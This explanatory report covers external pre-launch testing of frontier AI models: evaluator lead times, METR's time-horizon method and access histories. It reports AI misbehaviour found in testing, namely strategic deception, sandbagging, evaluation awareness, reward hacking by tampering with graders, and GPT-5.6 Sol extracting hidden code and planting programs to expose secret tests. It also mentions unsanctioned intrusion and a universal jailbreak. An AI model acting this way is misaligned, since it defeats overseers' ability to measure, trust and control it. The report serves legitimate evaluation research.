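# Staged Release of Frontier AI Models and Lead Time for Independent Long-Horizon Testing

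## How frontier models are released and who tests them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta develop such models. A new one can often do things its predecessor could not, and some of these abilities are dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone with laboratory work on a virus. Developers test for dangerous abilities in-house. Since OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, some developers have also let external evaluators test a model before the public can use it. External testing depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and the time available for it varies from launch to launch.

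### From training to the next model

The developer first trains the model on a vast amount of text and other data. Further rounds of training, called post-training, then shape how the model follows instructions, uses tools and responds to dangerous requests. At various points during training, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

The checkpoint that an evaluator tests may differ from the one that the developer launches. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a running list of its tests, includes an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a near-final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5 (April 2026). OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it provided both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3. Apollo found that the Opus 4 snapshot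 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied. Testing the snapshot alone cannot show whether the launched model did the same, because that depends on what Anthropic changed in between.

Developers often use a model for their own work, such as writing code or running experiments, well before they release it to the public. This is called internal deployment. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations like this, but could not make them highly robust against attempts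 to stop them. Some of the risk therefore comes before launch. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was still testing them for safety.

Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release. The developer then usually summarises their findings in a system card, a document published with the model that can run to more than 200 pages. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own rating of the model's risk in automated AI research as low.

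Even a test of the final checkpoint may miss part of what the public gets, because a product also includes safeguards such as filters, monitoring and rules about who may use which function. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration to check, as Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

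Some models then go through a limited release, in which the developer gives only a few users access or holds back some functions. When a developer does this deliberately and widens access as experience accumulates, it is called staged release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a small set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. That month, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 to the public but let only vetted users make certain cybersecurity requests. A developer can also sell one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, except that Fable has classifiers, smaller programs that screen its inputs and outputs.

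A developer's attention moves to the next model after the public launch, and often before it. In Apollo's list, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are dated 5 March, 23 April and 9 July 2026, with gaps of 49 and 77 days between them.

### The external evaluators

Few organisations can do this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says the field is still young and has too few organisations able to run rigorous and secure assessments. The same four organisations come up repeatedly.

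METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit. Its head, Beth Barnes, said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that its mission is to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening." METR has mostly measured capabilities, especially what a model can do by itself in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In 2024, Barnes expected tests of a model's motives and of the controls around it to become more important later, and the work on internal agents in 2026 was a step in that direction.

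Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Its tests give a model the chance to sabotage a task, switch off oversight or deceive its users. They also look for sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test, and for evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test as a test. In September 2025, Apollo found evidence of both sandbagging and evaluation awareness in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, so a test that finds no scheming is harder to interpret than it used to be.

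The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a government body and can therefore draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out a programme covering the help AI systems could give with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, their effects on society such as manipulation, their ability to act without oversight, and the strength of developers' safeguards. The institute considers the science too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

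Its American counterpart has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In 2026 the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Older documents, including the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, still carry the name CAISI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, with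 a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Its independence is less certain than it was because, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

More specialised groups work alongside these four. SecureBio, for example, tests knowledge of virology. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argued that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Such arrangements create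 embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside the developer during training and internal use as well as before launch. These arrangements are new, and most of the record so far comes from outside evaluators who had brief access to a model.

### What an evaluator receives

Outside evaluators normally use an interface to send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the system, including the option of training the model further. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often have only black-box access.

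Black-box access is far more useful when evaluators can also read the model's chain of thought and test a version with fewer safeguards. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it can show whether the model failed a task because it could not do it or because it chose not to. A version with fewer safeguards is useful because a model's refusal to help with an attack does not show whether it could have helped. Some evaluators therefore test a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one.

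OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that external evaluators of GPT-5 received early checkpoints and selected results from the company's own tests. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read the chain of thought directly. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators and says that no payment depends on the findings.

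Researchers often share a single, usage-capped connection to the model with other testers, Axios reported, and hit the cap before they can run a large test. An evaluator's access window consists of the days on which it can use the model, which may be fewer than the days between first access and launch.

### Long tasks and time horizons

The simplest test of a model is a set of questions with known answers. In other tests, the model works as an agent. The evaluator gives it a task and a scaffold, which is software that lets it run programs, read files and try again after an error. The AI Security Institute often hides a piece of text in a target computer system and asks the agent to find it, which makes success easy to score.

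A long-horizon task is a connected piece of work that would take a skilled person many hours, days or weeks. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Another example is the UK institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 could complete it.

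METR summarises a model's ability on such work as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. It calculates this from the model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. GPT-5, launched in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

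The figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long GPT-5 worked or how long it can run before breaking down. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans. The people are also new to the task, more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the project. Later models have gone well beyond GPT-5, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

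An evaluator can give a model thousands of short questions in parallel and score the answers quickly. In a long task, each step builds on the last, so one attempt can take hours or days. An evaluator who discovers a broken tool or a bad setting late in the run has to start over.

### A fixed number of days before launch

Long tests take time, and developers currently decide how much time evaluators get. In its simplest form, the proposal would require developers to give external evaluators the model a fixed number of days before launch. Versions differ in the number of days, who counts as an evaluator, and whether the law imposes the duty. Charnock and colleagues describe access arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days, or four calendar weeks.

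Whether such a rule would help depends on three lengths of time. Lead time is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the model's public launch. Testing time is the calendar time from first access to a result the evaluator will stand behind, including setting up, repeating failed runs and checking the scores. The release interval is the time between the launches of a model and its successor from the same developer. Such a rule sets only the lead time. Testing time depends on the tasks, the evaluator's staff and the quality of access, and the release interval depends on the developer's plans and its competitors.

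Suppose an evaluator gets a model on 1 March, the developer launches it on 15 March, the evaluator finishes testing on 5 April, and the successor comes out on 20 April. Lead time is 14 days, testing time is 35 days, and the release interval is 36 days. The result arrives three weeks after the public has started using the model and 15 days before a newer one replaces it. A guaranteed lead time of 35 days would move the launch to 5 April, the day the evaluator finishes. But the successor would also need 35 days. If the developer still released it on 20 April, the evaluator would have to receive it on 16 March and test both models at once for almost three weeks.

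## How long it takes to test a model on long tasks

METR needs at least one to two weeks of calendar time to measure one model's time horizon. The model could in theory finish its tasks in about a day. METR spends the rest of the time getting the model to work properly in its software, fixing what breaks, and checking whether the model's successes were real.

### METR's procedure

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. METR has since expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 version.

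When METR receives a new model, its staff first connect it to their systems and try to understand how it behaves. This takes longer if the model is unreleased, because METR has to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface.

The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting tools, prompts and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. METR does this on a small development set of tasks, separate from the larger test set, to avoid tuning its set-up to the tasks it scores. Staff choose a scaffold, which may be a general one or a developer's own product such as Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

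The testing software can change the result. When METR switched from its own Vivaria to the UK institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes were within METR's error bars, but o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly better under Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. An evaluator who skips elicitation to save a few days risks underestimating the model.

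METR then runs every task in the test set six times. Each run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Six runs of 228 tasks would make 1,368 runs, though METR gives the total as roughly 1,000. The runs are independent, so they can all happen at once, and in theory a day would be enough. In practice, METR has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to have a fault.

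After the runs finish, METR checks them for cheating. Agents sometimes get a passing score through what researchers call reward hacking, for example by tampering with the program that grades them. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the final scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, since a run that stopped at the limit may have failed only for that reason.

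### From runs to a time horizon

At this point METR has two things for each task: an estimate of how long it takes a person, and the model's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve to them, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The number h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half.

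In a hypothetical case where h is four hours and β is 1, the formula predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A larger β would make the predicted success rate fall more steeply around four hours. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from eight hours to 16.

METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It resamples the tasks and runs at random many times, refits the curve each time and measures how much the estimates vary. For Claude Opus 4.5, the original task collection gave an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors wrote in a note for METR that the true figure could just as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The same author acknowledged that a curve with only two adjustable parameters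 cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately, so improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon at 80% success.

The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose about as the formula assumes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Current models have horizons well beyond the flat stretch, so the formula's shape seems a smaller problem for testing them than the shortage of long tasks.

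### Work before, during and after access

Evaluators can do much of the work months before they have access to the new model, including writing tasks, timing people on them and building the testing software. For the January 2026 version, METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. Some faults will still go unnoticed until a stronger model exploits them.

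Testers need access to the model for set-up, elicitation and the runs. Running many tasks in parallel saves a great deal of time at these stages, but only if the developer allows enough simultaneous use. Under the shared usage caps described earlier, 1,000 independent runs have to wait in a queue. Instead of adding days for testing, the developer could raise the cap, which would shorten the test and need not delay the launch.

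Reviewers can continue reading the logs, correcting scores and fitting the curve after access ends. But if they discover in the second week that a broken tool spoiled the long runs, they need the model again to repeat them. They can't do this if access ends on the day the last run finishes.

A single long run is the hardest part to speed up, because its steps have to happen in order, so adding computers does not help. Starting six runs together protects the evaluator against bad luck in one of them, but a broken tool or wrong setting that they share will spoil all six.

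In a hypothetical schedule, an evaluator spends 3 days on set-up and elicitation, then starts a set of parallel runs, the longest of which lasts 5 days. A fault appears near the end, so the evaluator repeats the runs for another 5 days and then spends 3 days on review. The test takes 16 days in total. A rule that guaranteed 10 business days before launch would give the evaluator 14 calendar days, so the result would come 2 days after launch. Without the repeat, the test would take 11 days and finish before launch.

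### When a single run takes days

Some tests already run for several days. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without access to the original source code. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. The benchmark includes 25 programs, from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools.

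Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one MirrorCode program, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. The best AI versions of this program failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command. So a task that takes a person weeks can take a model hours, and an evaluator could repeat this one several times in 14 days. But an AI worked on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600, and a run that long would not fit in a 14-day window.

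For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens. The model writes 15 of the larger programs in two programming languages, with three attempts per program in each language, for a total of 90 attempts. If all 90 ran at the same time, they would finish within a week. If a usage cap allowed only 30 at a time, they could take up to three weeks, and if it allowed only ten, up to nine weeks.

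The table below applies the invented schedule to runs of different lengths, each with 3 days of set-up and 3 days of review. The 7-day run matches the leaderboard's limit, and the 19-day run matches the length of the long run that Epoch AI described.

| Longest run | No repeat | One full repeat | Two full repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 7 days | 8 days | 9 days |
| 5 days | 11 days | 16 days | 21 days |
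| 7 days | 13 days | 20 days | 27 days |
| 19 days | 25 days | 44 days | 63 days |

Ten business days are enough for every schedule with one-day runs, but for five-day and seven-day runs only if nothing goes wrong. Twenty business days, or 28 calendar days, leave room for two full repeats of a seven-day run, or for a single 19-day run. These totals are somewhat pessimistic, because an evaluator can review short runs while long ones continue and may notice a fault on the first day instead of the last.

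An evaluator can also shorten a test by giving the model a smaller budget. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. A model may fail under such a limit only because the money ran out. Scores obtained under different token budgets may therefore not be comparable. Epoch AI warns that the scores in its own paper cannot be compared directly with the leaderboard's, because for the paper it gave most attempts 1 billion tokens and no time limit, and used more programs and languages. If an evaluator cuts the budget to meet a launch date, the result is best read as a minimum of what the model can do.

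Even with more testing time, some doubt about MirrorCode would remain because its programs are open source and a model may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

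### The 16-hour ceiling

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as bracketing the model's ability. When a model solves nearly every task, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so very different time horizons fit the data about equally well.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this point in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. David Rein, also of METR, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

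Adding short tasks barely helps with this problem. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's task collection, points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes, more than a third of the collection, therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate of where it starts to fail.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, together with its warning about the 16-hour limit. It gave the model's time horizon as "at least 16hrs", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so one unusual task can change the estimate a lot.

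Another month with the same tasks would have narrowed that interval only a little. More runs reduce the random variation in each task's score, but the larger uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the collection. METR would have learned nothing from repeating the tasks that GPT-5 always passed or always failed. When METR revised the collection, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or more helped cut the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

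Cost is part of the reason METR has not written more long tasks, although according to the critique it has the money. The METR author's note describes both building tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive". METR contracts professionals with about five years' experience on average, and counts their times only when they finish the task. It has human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the other 26.

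In a hypothetical example, timing three experts on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours would require 2,400 hours of work, more than one person's working year, even if every attempt succeeded. Sixty experts could in principle do it in a week, but an evaluator would have to find and pay them, preferably long before a new model arrives.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans is a bigger problem for testing a particular model before launch than for tracking the general pace of AI progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the final figures. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons of individual models changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR had left out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task,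 raised them by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### METR's capability update of November 2026

METR published a broader set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

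The update adds more open-ended work to the time-horizon collection, along with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. On the tasks that a computer can score, progress remained exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a collection with tasks four times as long would cover two more doublings, or a little over seven months. Timing people on each new task would also take four times as long.

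METR also added tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, and that a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. This bar is evidently lower than the standard a design would have to meet for METR to use it.

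The update shows why measurement is getting harder. Most human times in the enlarged collection are estimates, so the longer scale is less reliable than the short one was. There are few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them, and nobody can score them automatically. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

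Tasks scored by expert judgment also change when evaluators have to do the work. For an ordinary software task, an evaluator writes the scoring program once, before access, and can reuse it on every model. When the task is to design an evaluation, an expert has to read each model's attempt after the run. This moves some of the work from the months before access to the days between the end of the runs and the launch, when evaluators have the least time to spare. More reviewers would help, although experts may disagree about what a good design looks like.

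Good results on such tests may not fully carry over to ordinary work. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original collection. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons for real work at 80% success. Faisal reports these estimates as about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and says extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Gaps this large probably depend far more on the tests' content and scoring than on how many days the tests ran.

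METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many software developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, which complicates workplace studies that measure how long each task takes.

### Which delays a longer window would relieve

More days before launch would help most when an evaluator already has suitable tasks but loses time to unforeseen problems, such as an unfamiliar interface, a faulty tool or many runs that need checking for cheating. METR's estimate starts at one to two weeks, so 14 calendar days leave little margin even for its standard procedure. Extending the period from 14 days to 28 would give the evaluator time to repeat failed runs of five to seven days, but not runs of about three weeks.

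Some delays are easier to reduce. A developer could raise the usage cap, or let evaluators debug the interface on an older model before the new one is ready. Evaluators could hire more reviewers. If these steps cut testing from 20 calendar days to 12, a guarantee of 10 business days, or about two weeks, would become long enough.

A longer access window would do much less to fix the shortage of long tasks and of data on how long people take to complete them. An evaluator could write a few tasks during four weeks of access, but building a large set and timing people on it takes money and expert labour well before the model arrives. For a model near the top of the range the tasks can measure, METR could complete every run in the full 28 days and still be unable to tell whether the time horizon was 10 hours or 50.

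## How much time outside evaluators have been given

In most recorded cases since 2024, outside evaluators have had between three working days and three weeks to test a model before its launch. METR had 10 business days with each of two Anthropic models in the late summer of 2026, which is about the minimum for its standard time-horizon test. The published figures are incomplete and measure different things. Some cover the time from first access to launch, some count only the days of access, and others count the days the evaluator spent working.

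Most of the figures up to April 2026 come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of statements from system cards and evaluators' reports. The author compiled it from research by Claude Opus 4.6, with spot checks and corrections, and advises anyone who needs verified figures to check the originals. The list includes only tests with a published length, so it may not be representative of the industry.

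### From months to days, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but did not say how long each expert could use the model. Red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) began testing successive snapshots of GPT-4o in early March 2024, and the model came out on 13 May. In both cases OpenAI was still working on the model while outsiders tested it.

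Later tests were much shorter. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the launch, so it had a lead time of nine days and an access window of six. In February 2025, METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, for both its own staff and outside groups. METR had somewhat longer to test o3, which OpenAI launched the same month. OpenAI put METR's work at 15 days, and METR put it at three weeks.

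The GPT-5 evaluation was a partial return to longer testing. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the model launched on 7 August, and shared preliminary results on 1 August, after three weeks of work. It concluded that GPT-5, and modest improvements on it, were unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or through rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control.

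METR's conclusion about GPT-5 also covered modest improvements, so METR could build on it when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It had preliminary findings ten days after receiving the first checkpoint. METR judged the new model a low-risk incremental improvement, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and no changes in design or training that would alter the risk. Without the earlier work on GPT-5, those ten days would probably have supported a weaker conclusion.

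Anthropic's testing windows that autumn were shorter. The UK institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before launch, and Apollo had less than a week. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice." Apollo still found the sandbagging and evaluation awareness described earlier. It takes far more testing to become confident that a model does not behave in a certain way than to show that it can, which requires only a few clear examples. Two months later, the UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days, and CAISI had one week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming.

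### Early 2026: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. By miclchen's count, the UK institute had three working days to test it and CAISI again had a week. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, a lead time of 12 days, but has indicated that it had less time than this for testing. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

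More time would probably have helped Apollo, which needed it to design experiments as well as run them. If the experiments had been ready in January, 12 days might have been enough. But an evaluator may not know which experiments it needs until it has seen how a new model behaves, and then preparation cannot fully replace access.

In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a limited time window, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This was the test that ran into the 16-hour ceiling on METR's tasks.

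SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, using its own biology tests. OpenAI's system card for the model is dated 23 April, so SecureBio had 21 days of lead time but tested for only eight. The other two weeks gave OpenAI time to respond to the findings. A law requiring 21 days of lead time would not by itself have guaranteed SecureBio more than eight days of testing.

### Claude Mythos 5: no upper bound

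In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks rather than its full collection, hoping this minimal set would quickly show the limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally did better on these tasks than the early version of Mythos Preview had, and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

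The 38 tasks were not hard enough to set an upper bound, and METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. It nevertheless believed that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment mainly on its own tests and its knowledge of earlier models, plus a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR said a more confident assessment would require "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer." A longer access window would provide only the time. METR did not state how long it had access to the model.

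### GPT-5.6 Sol: three answers from one test

OpenAI gave METR fuller access to GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (OpenAI's name for a helpful-only model), and the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up its Codex software for outside testers. METR started running its usual time-horizon tasks, but found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put hidden programs in its intermediate submissions, and these programs revealed details of the secret tests.

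METR normally counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

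Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated could understate its ability, and counting it as a success could overstate it, since the model may or may not have been able to do the task honestly. With more days, METR could have closed the loopholes and repeated the affected runs. It could also have varied the instructions, since it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks influences how often a model cheats. But a capable model may find new loopholes in the repaired tasks, and nobody can tell in advance how many rounds of repair they would need.

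In the end METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. These conclusions depended in large part on OpenAI's own figures, even though METR had unusually good access for this test.

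METR focused on the model's capabilities rather than its motives, but it noticed cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that these were easy to see and that OpenAI had itself detected and disclosed incidents. If a later model showed fewer such signs, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks ordinary testing before launch cannot determine whether this has happened, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

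SecureBio tested the same model and reached firmer conclusions. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model beat every model the group had tested on three of four sets of biology questions, and beat every human expert on all four. The largest improvement over GPT-5.5 was on a set covering knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, where it scored 68%, about nine percentage points higher. It also did well on longer tasks. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from their papers, it recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. SecureBio's experts then questioned the railfree version and found that its judgment was limited enough that it still needed human input.

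SecureBio based these conclusions on its own tests. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Questions with known answers and scores from human experts are much easier to interpret than a long software task in which the model may have cheated, so the difference between the two evaluators' results may have nothing to do with how long each had the model. Neither evaluator stated that length of time in its summary.

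Both groups published after OpenAI had decided to start with a limited preview. OpenAI explained in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it limited the 26 June release to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. SecureBio tested the safeguards during this stage and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best-performing models. The full system card, published on 9 July, also included the UK institute's tests of alignment and of how easily the model can be monitored, and Apollo's tests for sandbagging.

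### Ten business days for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning, for the evaluation that METR (2026) published on 1 September. But METR based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks the company's AI research. METR also used one source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

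METR complemented this with only three tests of its own. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In another, Sunlight, an agent has to carry out open-ended research and write a report. In the third, the model has to reason about a set of conceptual arguments.

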